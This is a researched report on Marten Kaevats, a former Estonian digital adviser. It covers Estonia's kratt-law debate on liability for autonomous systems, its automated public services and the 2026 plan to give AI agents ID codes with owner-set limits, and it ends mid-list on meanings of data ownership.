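# Marten Kaevats on AI agents, digital government and liability since leaving office

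## Who Marten Kaevats is and what he has said since leaving office

Marten Kaevats is an Estonian architect and city planner who served as his country's National Digital Adviser and later became an independent consultant. While in office he started Estonia's public debate on the "kratt law", a proposed law on liability for autonomous software and robots. He also argued for "invisible government", his name for public services that citizens receive without applying, and co-founded GovStack, an international initiative that specifies reusable components for digital government.

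Estonia has about 1.3 million people, and nearly all of them have a digital identity. Whitehouse (2019) reported in *Enabling e-government*, based on an interview with Kaevats, that they use it to sign contracts, file taxes, order prescriptions and vote. Voters cast about 30% of ballots digitally at the time. Public agencies already exchanged records through a common data layer, the X-Road. With those systems in place, Estonian officials could turn to the newer questions of what software may do on a citizen's behalf and who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

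### Kratt, AI agent and legal personality

In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant creature that its master builds to do work. Estonian officials borrowed the word as an everyday name for an AI system. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments, used it that way in a podcast episode with Kaevats while he was in office. The episode's announcement, *Opportunities and challenges of using AI for public service provision*, introduces the kratt as a new creature that helps the government deploy public services. The term is broad enough to cover both a program that sorts incoming letters and a robot that delivers parcels.

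An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person or organisation by taking actions itself. For example, an agent would file a parking permit application and pay the fee, whereas a chatbot that explains how to apply only gives information. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes a plan for AI to act for people, companies or organisations within clearly defined limits, in a way that others can verify and audit. Prime Minister Kristen Michal's government announced the plan in June 2026, years after Kaevats left his post.

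Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. People and companies have it, so a court can order a company to pay damages from its own assets. Because a car has no legal personality, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car has to find a person or company to hold responsible. In January 2019 Kaevats suggested to Whitehouse that algorithms could be given legal status as separate entities, so that courts could rule on their liabilities as they do with companies.

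Software can act for someone without having legal personality. For example, an agent can submit a form while the law treats the submission as its owner's act. This distinction separates Kaevats's 2019 suggestion, which was about legal status, from the government's 2026 plan, which is about identifying agents and limiting what they may do.

### From city planning to the Government Office

Kaevats has a master's degree in architecture and urban planning from the Estonian Academy of Arts. He was active in civil society before he worked for the state. He helped found the New World Society (Uue Maailma Selts) in 2007 and founded Community Tools, an open-source web platform for communities, in 2008. A 2021 speaker biography, *Marten Kaevats*, credits the society with a "revolution in civil society". Conference biographies are promotional, so the phrase is better evidence of how organisers presented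 him than of what the society achieved.

Much of the next part of his career involved self-driving cars. He led the curatorial team of the 2015 Tallinn Architecture Biennale, titled "Self Driven City", according to *Marten Kaevats*, a speaker biography from CogX. That same year he joined the Estonian government's talent programme. He completed it in 2017, according to *Marten Kaevats*, a biography from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

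Whitehouse reported that three and a half years before their interview, Kaevats could not have imagined working in the civil service, let alone enjoying it. By 2019 he spoke of a "sense of mission" and found the Estonian public sector more open to new ideas than the country's businesses. He explained in GovInsider's *Estonia's vision for an 'invisible government'* that architecture and city planning are about "complexity and complex systems", and that this led him to digital policy. He came to call his discipline "governance architecture", which the 2021 biography describes as the study of how scalable technologies affect the social and spatial behaviour of people and communities. The biography gives his goal as building systems of government that can adapt, because nobody can predict the future they will have to serve.

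Kaevats worked on the change that opened all of Estonia's public roads to tests of self-driving vehicles in 2017. That work led to the subject he became known for, the legal framework for AI. PINC's *Marten Kaevats*, a conference speaker page, presents self-driving cars as the reason for defining such a framework and adds that he saw a much larger scope for it. Once a state allows driverless cars on ordinary roads, somebody has to work out who pays after a crash, and the same question arises when software makes a harmful decision in a hospital or a benefits office.

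### What the adviser could decide

Kaevats's title can suggest more power than he had. The 2021 biography calls him, unofficially, the Chief Innovation Officer of Estonia and credits him personally with legalising the self-driving tests. But he worked in the Government Office of Estonia, whose mission is to support the government and the prime minister. An adviser in such an office can propose a change, draft it and persuade ministries to accept it, but ministers and parliament make the rules. The credit therefore probably means that he prepared the change and pushed for it.

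Kaevats was never deputy secretary general for digital development, the official in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications who had executive responsibility for the state's computer systems. *Konkursiteade*, the Government Office of Estonia's recruitment notice for the post, describes its holder as the state's head of IT, with duties that include raising the quality of public digital services, keeping the digital state running and ensuring national cybersecurity. ERR News' *Replacement deputy secretary general for digital development may be scrapped* reported that some people saw the post almost as the job of a "digital tsar".

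Estonia's way of running digital government limited the centre further. Kaevats told Whitehouse that since about 2012 the centre had set national standards, protocols and expectations, while each agency built its own systems around them to suit its needs. An adviser in that arrangement depends heavily on persuasion, and much of what Kaevats said in office was advice to officials who controlled budgets. He complained, for example, that governments buy large IT systems piece by piece to fit annual budgets, so the systems are already going out of date when they are finished. He wanted civil servants to think of themselves as "enablers", and he believed mindset and trust mattered more to digital services than technology.

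He was open about the speculative side of the job. He called himself an "in-house visionary" to GovInsider and a "professional dreamer" in an interview with the trade publication UKAuthority, which Say wrote up in *Estonia's new dreams for e-government*. In that interview he forecast that Estonia could automate 85% of government bureaucracy within six years. The figure was his own estimate of what was possible, and nothing in the interview indicates that the Estonian government had adopted it as a target.

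### When he left

Kaevats left the post at some point between September 2021 and the end of May 2023. In September 2021, the Swiss business school IMD quoted him as National Digital Adviser of Estonia in *The data monetization trend calls for a common framework* (2021), its account of a panel on trust in the use of data. *Marten Kaevats*, a biography for the 2023 e-Governance Conference in Tallinn, calls him the former National Digital Adviser and says he was working as an independent consultant who helped organisations with their digital transformation. Only a resignation notice or a staff record would narrow the range.

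Two details in the 2023 biography could mislead a reader about this period. His title there, "Digital Advisor and Government Architect", sounds like his old one but describes a consultant. The biography also lists him as co-founder of GovStack, but the 2021 biography already did so while he was in office.

The later biography also makes a larger claim about his influence. The 2021 biography calls him the initiator of Estonian AI policy, while the 2023 one calls him the initiator of the country's "AI policy, law and practice". "Initiator" is a fair word for somebody who started a public debate, but it does not establish that Estonia passed the law he had argued for.

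### The record since then

The known record of what Kaevats has said in public since leaving office consists of one workshop, and the published material contains none of his words from it.

The workshop, part of the 2023 e-Governance Conference, was about Brazil's digital government. The conference programme lists Kaevats as a speaker alongside Ilson Bressan and Murilo Lico of Valid, a Brazilian digital identity company, with Endrik Randoja of the Estonian firm Worksup as moderator. According to the programme, the workshop would compare the Brazilian government's difficulties with those of other countries. The main topics listed were data management, digital infrastructure and citizen engagement, and did not include AI.

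The slides, Valid's *From challenges to opportunities* (2023), are dated 31 May 2023 and show how the organisers planned the 45 minutes. Participants would first spend five minutes writing two notes, one on the highlights of the conference so far and one on the "pain points" at home. In the Portuguese version, the second note is about the participant's own state or municipality, which suggests that the organisers expected Brazilian state and municipal officials. Participants would then have ten minutes for discussion and five to sort the notes into themes. The next 20 minutes were for "Practical Advice", and the slide for that part has Kaevats's name on it, with his first name misspelt as "Martin". The final five minutes were for closing.

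The slide contains no advice. The order of the agenda suggests that Kaevats was to respond to whatever problems the participants had raised, in which case he may never have prepared a text. It remains unknown what he recommended to the Brazilians, or whether he held up Estonia as a model or warned them against copying it.

The same conference had a second session on Brazil, also moderated by Randoja, that is easy to confuse with this one. In it, Fernando Santos of the Brazilian company X-VIA Tecnologia spoke about using X-Road to exchange data across a country of 26 states and more than 200 million people. The programme does not list Kaevats in that session, so the argument for X-Road in the session description cannot be attributed to him.

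Kaevats may well have made other statements. He is Estonian and speaks about Estonian policy, so they are most likely to be in Estonian podcasts or the archives of the public broadcaster ERR, the newspaper Postimees, the news site Delfi and the cultural weekly Sirp. A full search of those archives could change the count. His biography describes him as a consultant on digital transformation, so he has probably also given a good deal of private advice, which leaves no public record.

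The existing record since he left office contains no statement from him on liability for autonomous systems, legal personality for software, AI agents, accountability for automated decisions or citizens' control of their personal data. The workshop comes closest to the question of Estonia as an example for other states, but only its announced topics survive. It took place three years before the government announced digital identities for AI agents, so it doesn't show what he thinks of them.

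His known arguments on all these subjects therefore date from his years in office. The Whitehouse interview is from January 2019 and the IMD panel is from September 2021. The e-Governance Academy's podcast announcement and the PINC speaker page are harder to date and could be mistaken for recent comment, but both call him National Digital Adviser, which puts them before his departure.

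## Liability for autonomous systems and the outcome of the kratt law

The kratt law began with the practical problem of whom to claim against when a machine that nobody is directly controlling hurts somebody. The owner may have had no way of preventing the accident, and the manufacturer may have sold a machine that later learned new behaviour. If the software is open source, many people may have written parts of it.

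The Estonian government received a legal analysis of this problem in October 2017. Roland Pihlakas, a member of the government AI taskforce's legal working group, selected its main passages on accountability for *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist* (Pihlakas, 2018) and slightly reworded some of them. The excerpts include the definitions of all the options.

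Estonian law already gave an injured person two routes to compensation. Under risk liability, whoever keeps a source of special danger, such as a car, pays for the harm it causes even without being at fault. Under producer liability, the manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, but the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which is hard when the defect is in the software. The legal analysis predicted problems of proof under both rules and discussed putting a "black box" recorder in cars. It still favoured keeping risk liability for self-driving vehicles, because compulsory insurance would make the risk acceptable to owners.

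### The options in the 2017 analysis

The lawyers started from self-driving cars but proposed rules for robots in general, so that parliament would not have to write a new law for each new technology. They described four scenarios.

The most ambitious proposal would have created the "robot-agent". An owner could enter an intelligent robot in a public register, which would give it a limited capacity to hold rights or make transactions. It would be neither a thing nor a person, and courts would apply the rules for things or for persons as the situation required. An unregistered robot would remain a thing.

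The lawyers took the details from the rules for people with limited legal capacity, and offered three ways to set the robot's limits:

- The keeper acts as the robot's guardian, except for a list of contracts that the robot may make itself.
- The keeper consents to a transaction beforehand or, in some cases, approves it afterwards.
- The keeper gives the robot "pocket money", which it can spend on any transaction the sum allows.

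In each case the register would show the limits in real time, so that anyone dealing with the robot could check them.

Another scenario would have kept the robot as property, much as Estonian law treats animals, while recognising that an owner can consent to a transaction through it. If a refrigerator ordered milk, the order would count as its owner's. A more cautious scenario proposed a separate robotics act that would define an intelligent robot and set out the rights, duties and liability of its maker and keeper. The robot would have no legal capacity and could not pass on its owner's consent. The narrowest scenario would have changed only the rules on motor vehicles.

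None of these scenarios made the robot a legal person. The lawyers were convinced that personhood for robots was neither necessary nor sensible, then or in the foreseeable future. They reasoned that a robot, however intelligent, carries out a task set by its maker or keeper, so the law should treat it as representing somebody else.

### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Delivery robots were already in use on Estonian pavements when the lawyers were writing. In June 2017 parliament allowed them to travel without human assistants at up to 6 km/h, according to The National's *Estonia sets the pace for robot regulations*. The user needed liability insurance and had to display contact details on the robot. The law firm NJORD Law says the possessor of such a robot is liable in the same way as the driver of an ordinary car.

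Suppose a delivery company's robot makes an error at a crossing and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Nobody was steering it, and the company had maintained it properly. Under the 2017 rules, the pedestrian would claim against the company, and its insurer would pay. She could also claim against the manufacturer if she could prove a defect.

Robot-agent status would not change this. The lawyers saw no reason to treat a robot as capable of committing a civil wrong, so even a registered robot would not be liable to the pedestrian, and the company or its insurer would still pay. The new status would matter if the robot had made a contract, for example by paying for a charging point on the way.

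If the robot were property through which the company could give consent, the company would again pay as its keeper, much as a dog's owner pays for a bite. Under a separate robotics act, who paid would depend on how parliament divided liability between keeper and maker. The excerpts don't specify that division, but the lawyers' support for risk liability suggests the keeper would pay first. A reform limited to motor vehicles would probably leave the delivery robot under its own existing rules, and the keeper would still pay.

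So the same company would probably have to compensate the pedestrian under all four scenarios. The choice between them mattered much more for contracts than for injuries, where the hard part was proving a software defect against the manufacturer. A new legal status for the robot would not have made that easier.

### What Kaevats argued in office

Kaevats argued publicly for legislation soon after the lawyers finished. In Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*, he said the government wanted a law on liability for AI and bots, "although many do not understand the need for it". He considered existing traffic rules inadequate for driverless cars, which he called "just robots on wheels".

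Kaevats told Emerging Europe that the "first full draft of the law" had come out on 16 October 2017. The analysis that Pihlakas excerpted is dated 15 October, so Kaevats was probably referring to the same document, which was a set of options and not yet a bill. The article also claimed that the draft would give "human" liabilities to all bots, which goes well beyond anything in the excerpts.

Kaevats's own description was narrower. He said the government intended to give every AI "representative rights" so that "it can buy and sell services and goods on your behalf". On this view, the AI's actions bind its owner, which is close to what the lawyers had proposed. He expected small changes to other laws at first and, in the long term, "a completely new paragraph in legal history".

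By 2018 the debate had turned to whether one rule should cover all algorithms. *AI and the Kratt momentum*, an unsigned article from Invest in Estonia, the state's investment promotion service, reported that opinion leaned towards "general algorithmic liability" instead of rules for each sector. Under sector rules, parliament would write separate laws for products such as cars, medical software and trading programs, and a new kind of product could be left uncovered. A general rule would cover it from the start. The article does not quote Kaevats, but the position fits what he had said in 2017 about a law for every AI.

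Invest in Estonia also described a separate legal status for algorithms, similar to that of companies, as the most discussed idea. Kaevats made the same comparison in his January 2019 interview with Whitehouse. Separate status went further than representative rights and raises a problem that they do not. A delivery robot, unlike a company, has no assets of its own, so if it were a separate entity without insurance, the pedestrian could win in court and receive nothing. The idea would therefore need a rule forcing owners to fund or insure their algorithms, and Kaevats is not known to have proposed one.

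### The taskforce rejects legal personality

Invest in Estonia expected a draft bill to reach parliament by June 2019, but that May Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) advised the government that the country did not need a "kratt act".

The taskforce reasoned, much as the 2017 lawyers had, that kratts are human tools and express somebody's intention even when that person has given them a lot of freedom. It knew of no "super agents" with intentions independent of people. It argued that making an AI agent a subject of law would create "illusionary legal certainty" and leave liability unsolved. The taskforce also rejected a central register of autonomous technologies as regulating too far in advance, and the robot-agent scenario could not have worked as designed without one.

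The taskforce recommended rules for attributing a kratt's acts to others, rather than a new status for kratts. In private relationships, a kratt's act would count as its user's. When a public authority used a kratt, the state would be responsible for its acts and could not avoid that responsibility by blaming the developer or errors in the data. The taskforce also wanted criminal law to specify when a crime committed through a kratt counts as the crime of the person or company behind it.

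The taskforce's main principle for dividing losses was that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even when the system is unpredictable. The delivery company would therefore pay the pedestrian and could then try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer. The taskforce saw no immediate need to class all kratts as sources of special danger and left judges to decide case by case. It did suggest stricter liability for especially sensitive uses, such as medical applications and service robots, and a review of consumers' burden of proof.

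Two people on the taskforce had spoken in favour of a new legal status. Siim Sikkut, who chaired it, had told The National in 2017 that he saw advantages in raising AI to the same legal level as natural and legal persons. Kaevats, a member, had suggested separate legal status to Whitehouse only four months earlier, so his membership does not show that he had changed his mind. A separate working group, to which he did not belong, worked on the legal questions.

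### From accidents to automated decisions

Under the government's AI action plan for 2019–2021, the Ministry of Justice (Justiitsministeerium) was then to draft the necessary changes to existing law. In response, it issued *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020), a legislative intent, which is the paper a ministry issues before it drafts a bill. The ministry nicknamed it the "krati VTK", where VTK is the Estonian abbreviation for a legislative intent.

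The name "kratt law" stuck, but the ministry was now working on a different problem, the effect of algorithms on fundamental rights and the lack of general rules for automated decisions by public authorities. Its examples came from the public sector abroad. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm had stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people, and its error rate was later found to be 10–15%. In Houston, a school operator that had used an algorithm in dismissing teachers could not explain in court how the algorithm worked.

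Some Estonian authorities could already issue decisions without an official's direct involvement. The tax authority had been able to do so since January 2019, and the unemployment insurance fund could register a jobseeker automatically after checking state databases. The Ministry of Justice considered this suitable where the authority had almost no discretion and only had to check existing data. It warned that a general power to use AI for administrative decisions would not meet constitutional requirements, because taxation, policing, immigration and social benefits each need their own safeguards.

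Estonia never passed a general kratt law. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, who was a member of the taskforce's legal working group, gives two reasons in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*. A 2019 study that the government commissioned from Tallinn University of Technology advised against a comprehensive AI law because the issues were too varied and much of the technology was too immature to regulate meaningfully. Then, when the European Commission announced its plans for an AI regulation in 2021, the government dropped the idea of a general national law and worked on the EU regulation instead.

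Kaevats has made no known public comment on this outcome since leaving office.

### Objections and replies

The earliest objection came from Triniti, a law firm that had prepared a legal analysis for the economy ministry. It warned that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities "goes against Europe's humanist history of law", The National reported. Sikkut replied that "myths and stereotypes" were getting in the way, such as the fear that robots were taking over everything, and that every new technology raises such questions.

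Sikkut's reply does not address the legal point, but Kaevats's "representative rights" partly do. An AI that can only bind its owner has no interests of its own for the law to protect, so the objection from humanism is much weaker against his proposal, though it remains serious against separate legal status. Supporters of separate status could answer that companies have legal personality without being human, but people own and run companies, and a company's status gives creditors a fund to claim against. A robot's status would help an injured person only if somebody provided money to pay claims.

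Ivo Pilving approached the subject from public law. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*, which he published with Mikiver in 2020 while chairing the Administrative Law Chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court, examined how algorithmic decisions fit the principles of administrative law. He was blunter in an undated set of slides, *Kratid võimu juures*. Under a heading that ruled out a "leniency programme" for public bodies, he argued that an authority that uses a kratt remains responsible for it and that personifying the kratt is impermissible.

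Pilving added that product liability does not suit the public sector. The slides give no reason, but it may be that an official decision calls for a different remedy than a robot accident. A person who wrongly loses a benefit wants a court to find the decision unlawful and make the state pay. Under product liability, that person would have to pursue a software supplier and prove a technical defect.

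Pilving did, however, want a law on the state's own use of kratts, which would require authorisation from at least a minister. He thought an act of parliament should authorise any kratt whose decisions interfere heavily with people's rights. Kaevats and Pilving agreed that Estonia needed a law on kratts, but Kaevats wanted a general law that would let AI act for its owner, while Pilving wanted to limit what officials could hand over to it. In their known replies, the supporters do not answer Pilving directly.

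### The law in December 2026

The Estonian government has tried twice to write general rules for automated decisions into the Administrative Procedure Act. The first bill lapsed when parliament's term ended. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs then prepared a second and asked for comments by the end of 2025. This bill would let any authority with the power to make a decision choose whether an official or a computer program makes it.

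The ministry itself had called this kind of general power unconstitutional in 2020. It now argues that software can handle even discretionary decisions if officials set the criteria in advance. For example, a program could decide whether to charge interest on a late tax payment based on the length of the delay and the taxpayer's history. A person who disagreed could ask for a human to check the result. The ministry also points out that human officials make mistakes and sometimes fail to give reasons.

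Paloma Krõõt Tupay and Monika Mikiver rejected this reasoning in Tartu Ülikooli õigusteaduskond's *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), the University of Tartu law faculty's opinion on the bill. Mikiver, Pilving's co-author, had been an adviser at the Ministry of Justice in 2020. The two lawyers objected that the bill does not distinguish routine decisions from ones that seriously affect people's rights. They argued that a human check on request comes too late, because the program has already made the decision and the person affected may not understand it well enough to challenge it. A biased program also repeats its error in every similar case, whereas an official's error may affect only one.

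They also pointed out a gap in the State Liability Act. The act treats the public authority as the party that causes damage, but one section refers to damage caused by a natural person, which does not fit a computer program well. In 2022, Pilving had proposed that the act state explicitly that an information system's actions count as the authority's own. The taskforce had asked for the same clarity in 2019, but the law still lacked it when the University of Tartu School of Law sent its opinion on 6 February 2026. It is unconfirmed whether parliament has since passed the administrative procedure bill.

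For accidents such as the pedestrian's, the main changes have come from the EU. *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability* (Luik and Kinkar, 2025) describes two proposals that the European Commission published in September 2022. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have let injured people ask a court for access to evidence and introduced presumptions to help them prove that someone's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

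The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which extends the rules on defective products to AI systems. It also eases the problem of proof that the Estonian lawyers identified in 2017. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

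Luik and Kinkar would rely mainly on insurance for autonomous vehicles. Risks can come from the operator, the manufacturer or outsiders such as hackers, and a fully autonomous vehicle may have no driver who is liable for any of them. They want to adapt compulsory motor insurance to cover these risks, so that victims do not have to deal with several parallel compensation systems. Estonia's 2017 rules for delivery robots had already taken a similar approach by requiring the user to have liability insurance.

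EU member states, including Estonia, have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so a pedestrian suing the manufacturer of an older delivery robot that injured her would still have to prove the defect under the old rules.

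## AI agents that act for citizens

While the kratt law dealt with what happens after a machine causes harm, Kaevats's idea of "invisible government" concerned people's everyday dealings with the state. He told GovInsider that the best service was "something that you even didn't notice you got".

In an invisible government, a life event such as a birth triggers the service. Kaevats told Say that both new parents would receive a message with congratulations, the amount and date of their payments from the state and the municipality, and confirmation that kindergarten was taken care of. They could change the baby's name, but they would not have to apply for anything. Estonia planned to offer automated services for five life events, including births, bereavements and unemployment. Kaevats called these services a first step towards "abolishing bureaucracy".

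### Who starts the service

This approach works best where the state already knows about the event and the law leaves little to decide. When a child is born, a register records the birth and the law sets the benefit, so a computer can pay it. A parking permit is different because the state can't tell from a register who wants one. Someone has to request it, which an AI agent can do.

When a state pays a benefit without an application, it acts under its own legal powers and is responsible for its own mistakes. An agent that applies for a permit, by contrast, acts on a citizen's instructions, so the city needs to check that the citizen gave them. The law may treat the agent's mistakes as the citizen's own.

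When Kaevats talks about births and the other life events, he is describing services that the state starts. His clearest statement about an agent that the citizen instructs is from 2017, when he wanted AI to have "representative rights" to buy and sell on its owner's behalf.

He also described something in between, a virtual assistant or "Siri for services" that Estonia was building to guide people through their dealings with the government. Citizens would talk to it, but the state would build it and decide what it could do. Kaevats sometimes conflated this assistant with services that need no instructions. He told GovInsider that the assistant would spare parents from worrying about kindergarten because "everything has been taken care of", which sounds more like such a service. But he recognised that an assistant raised a legal question, saying "we need to figure out the human-algorithm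 legal relationship".

Kaevats is not known to have added to or changed any of this since leaving office, so it is unclear whether he still thinks the state should build the assistant now that commercial software can do much of the same work.

### The 85% forecast and Bürokratt

Kaevats's six-year deadline for Estonia to be able to automate 85% of government bureaucracy was probably 2025. Say's interview is undated, but in it Kaevats promised the birth service "by the end of this year", the same deadline he gave GovInsider. He also told GovInsider about a new AI taskforce and a proposal he hoped to present towards the middle of the year. The government formed that taskforce in August 2018, according to França (2026), in *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces*, a University of Tartu master's thesis. The GovInsider interview therefore most likely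 dates from early 2019, and Say's from 2019. If the date for Say's interview is a year off, the deadline was 2024 or is the end of 2026.

The forecast is hard to test because Kaevats did not explain what the 85% referred to, which could be services, individual decisions or officials' working hours. Say reported that 99% of Estonia's state services were already online, but an online service can still require an official to read each form and make the decision.

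The software Kaevats described to Say helped officials. One system used satellite images to check whether farmers had mown their fields, as EU subsidy rules required. An inspector still visited the farmers who had not. The system cost €100,000 to develop and saved an estimated €750,000 in its first year. Another system profiled unemployed people to direct them to suitable jobs. Kaevats said the share who stayed in their new jobs for at least six months had risen from 45% to 74%. Changes in the labour market may have contributed to that rise.

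Bürokratt, Estonia's shared system of virtual assistants, is the closest thing to the assistant Kaevats had described. According to França's timeline, officials developed and tested it in 2020 and 2021, launched a first version in 2022, and from 2023 extended it into a network of chatbots on government websites. The roadmap for the end of 2025 still focused on laying the foundations for nationwide use. It included a language model that draws its answers from a fixed body of documents, and a central component to let the chatbots communicate securely.

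By September 2025, the language-model version was live on one agency's website and more than ten other agencies were testing it, according to *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides*, slides by Liutkevičius (2025), the head of a government AI and innovation unit. Liutkevičius reported very good feedback but gave no figures.

The Information System Authority (RIA), the state agency that developed Bürokratt, describes it in fairly modest terms on its web page *Artificial Intelligence*: an assistant that helps people find information about public services and directs them to a customer service representative if it can't help. It can tell someone how to get a permit, but the person still has to apply for it.

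Two master's theses help explain the slow progress, though neither measured how much bureaucracy Estonia had automated. *Barriers and Enablers of Implementing AI Enabled E-Government Services* (Ruiz, 2025) is based on eight interviews with people involved in the project. Ruiz found that Estonia's digital infrastructure and strategic ambition helped, while limited data, scarce resources and poorly aligned governance hindered delivery. Eight interviews are enough to identify obstacles but not to establish how much delay each caused.

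França studied public documents about Bürokratt from 2020 to 2025, including strategies, budget papers, news articles and academic studies. He asked how firmly elected politicians, outside organisations, citizens and democratic rules were connected to the way the state runs the system. França found strong links to ministers, but citizens appeared mainly as users and had few visible ways to influence or contest the system. Documents can miss informal influence, so the study is better evidence about official procedures than about everything that happened.

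This finding also points to a weakness in invisible government. Parents who receive a benefit automatically don't have to look at the rules and figures, as they would when filling in an application, so they may never notice if the state has calculated the amount wrongly.

Kaevats's forecast looks far too optimistic. If Estonia had been close to automating 85% of its bureaucracy by 2025, Bürokratt, its best-known assistant, would probably have been doing more than answering questions. Bürokratt is only part of what he was forecasting, though, since the state can automate a tax decision or a benefit payment without a chatbot. Ruiz cites a European Commission count of 59 public-sector uses of AI in Estonia by 2024, but that count does not show how much of the state's work those systems do, and no known figure measures automation across the whole government.

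### How the AI ID code would work

Under the government's 2026 plan, citizens would choose and instruct their AI agents themselves. The plan came out of Eesti.ai, a national programme that aims to use AI to raise the value of people's work and grow the economy. Prime Minister Kristen Michal and a group of entrepreneurs launched the programme in January (Estonian Government, *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs*, 2026). Markus Villig, founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, chairs its advisory board, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is a member (ComplexDiscovery, *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*).

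The board proposed digital identities for AI agents, and on 17 June the government announced that Michal had backed the idea. Michal called the new identity "an AI personal identification code" in a post reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Kaevats is not known to have commented on the plan or taken part in it.

Stan (2026) explained in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* that the code would let people use a bot without handing it their entire digital identity. The announcement included few technical details. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gives the fullest account of the design in *Built for Delegation* (2026). He describes the options under discussion and stresses that his views are personal and do not reflect government policy.

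The first step is to give the agent a separate identity. Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies all use to identify them. The code is not secret, and nobody can log in with it alone. In the design Ilves describes, a person would request a second code in the same format, probably starting with a 9. The state would keep this code in a separate register and link it to the person.

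Ilves expects the second code to be a single machine identity for each person, through which all of their agents can act, because somebody might use dozens of agents and replace them often. He writes that Estonia is not now aiming to give agents new rights or legal personhood. In that respect the plan resembles Kaevats's "representative rights" and is less radical than some of the headlines about it, such as Bloomberg's, which referred to "legal rights" for bots.

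Next, the owner limits what the agent may do. The Government of Estonia's examples are an agent that may only view data, one that may prepare a document and one that may draw up a payment. Estonians already grant each other such permissions. An accountant, for example, files a company's tax return under her own identity, using rights the company has given her. The tax authority's website offers more than 190 separate permissions. Each grant records who gave the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. Ilves argues that the same system should be able to include software.

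The government also wants owners to be able to cap an agent's spending at a specific sum, much as a company can let an employee prepare payments while a board member approves the large ones. It did not explain who would enforce the cap. The bank could, but only if it could read the limit the owner had set.

An owner also needs to be able to withdraw the agent's authority. The June announcement did not mention revocation, though limits that the owner controls would be of little use without it. RIA has made revocation a principle of its own project on agents.

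The last element is an audit trail of the agent's actions. If many agents share one machine identity, the log must also record which one acted. Otherwise an owner who finds a strange application could tell that her software sent it, but not which agent to switch off.

### Reason Reserve

An agent's code is useful only if public offices can check it. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project to prepare them for this. The project runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of €1 million from the Government Office's innovation fund. According to RIA, the AI identity initiative deals with how a person or business gives authority to an agent, while Reason Reserve deals with how a public office verifies that authority and records what the agent did.

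Researchers outside Estonia have called for the same kind of check. In *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, South and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone dealing with an agent must be able to verify who gave it authority and exactly how far that authority goes.

RIA wants public offices to ask three separate questions about an agent:

- What information may it retrieve, for whom and for what purpose?
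- Which applications, submissions or changes may it make?
- When must a person review, confirm or sign something?

Permission to read a record should not automatically include permission to change it. Even an agent authorized to carry out a whole task may have to pause for its owner's signature.

RIA plans to test these checks on one complete public service. It says the work is also needed because, without common Estonian rules, public services could come to depend on foreign companies' proprietary systems or split into systems that do not work together. When RIA updated its page on 21 October 2026, it had not announced a date for consulting suppliers, and the detailed design still depended on analysis and testing.

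### An agent applies for a parking permit

Suppose Mari wants a one-month parking permit that costs €30, and she asks an AI agent to get it.

If the agent has no AI ID code, Mari lets it use her own login. It enters the city's website as Mari, fills in the form and pays from her bank account. The city and the bank see only Mari. The same login would let the agent into her tax and medical records, which it doesn't need to buy a parking permit. If it orders a one-year permit for €300 by mistake, the payment goes through and the records show that Mari ordered it. To shut the agent out, she has to change her login codes.

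With an AI ID code, Mari first sets the agent's limits. It may read her vehicle record, submit one parking application and spend up to €50, and its authority ends after a week. The agent then contacts the city under its own code. The city's system checks that the agent represents Mari and may submit this kind of application. If the law requires a signature, the agent stops and Mari signs. The payment system should refuse the €300 permit because it exceeds the cap. The agent cannot read her medical records, and she can cancel its authority at any time without affecting her own login.

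The system should work this way if the government and RIA carry out their plans. RIA also uses a permit application as an example, but it has not committed to testing one. In June, the government gave no start date for the codes, and Estonia is not known to have issued any by December 2026.

### Who pays for a mistake within the limits

Suppose the agent applies for a one-month permit but chooses the wrong parking zone. The application passes every check because the €30 fee is below the cap and Mari allowed this kind of application. She then parks outside her home and gets a fine.

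The records would show that Mari authorised one parking application and that the agent chose the zone, but not who should pay for the useless permit and the fine. The city could argue that the agent acted within its authority, so the application was Mari's. Mari could blame the company that made the agent, but its terms of service might exclude such losses. If the agent had relied on a faulty map from the city, she would have a better claim against the city.

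Michal said in June that it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible", but the announcement contained no rule for dividing losses. Under the AI Taskforce's 2019 recommendation, which never became a general law, Mari would pay first and then try to recover the money.

Ilves's comparison with an accountant is helpful on authority but much less so on liability. An accountant who files the wrong form has a contract with her client and money or insurance to pay compensation. An AI agent has none of these, and an ID code would not provide them.

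## Control of personal data and Estonia as an example for other states

To issue a parking permit, a city has to look up facts about the applicant in state databases, whether she applies herself or uses an AI agent. Kaevats held that those facts belong to her. He told Say that since 2000 Estonia had built a society in which every citizen owned their information, and that "from next year they will have control of that information".

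Kaevats used "control" to mean something like a power of attorney. Each piece of data would carry a token setting out how others could use it. People would log in with their digital identity, specify who could see which information, and withdraw permission whenever they liked. Someone could record that she was vegan, for example, so that any organisation serving her a meal would know.

Owning or controlling data can mean at least four things:

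- A property right would let a person sell her data, delete it or exclude everyone else from it.
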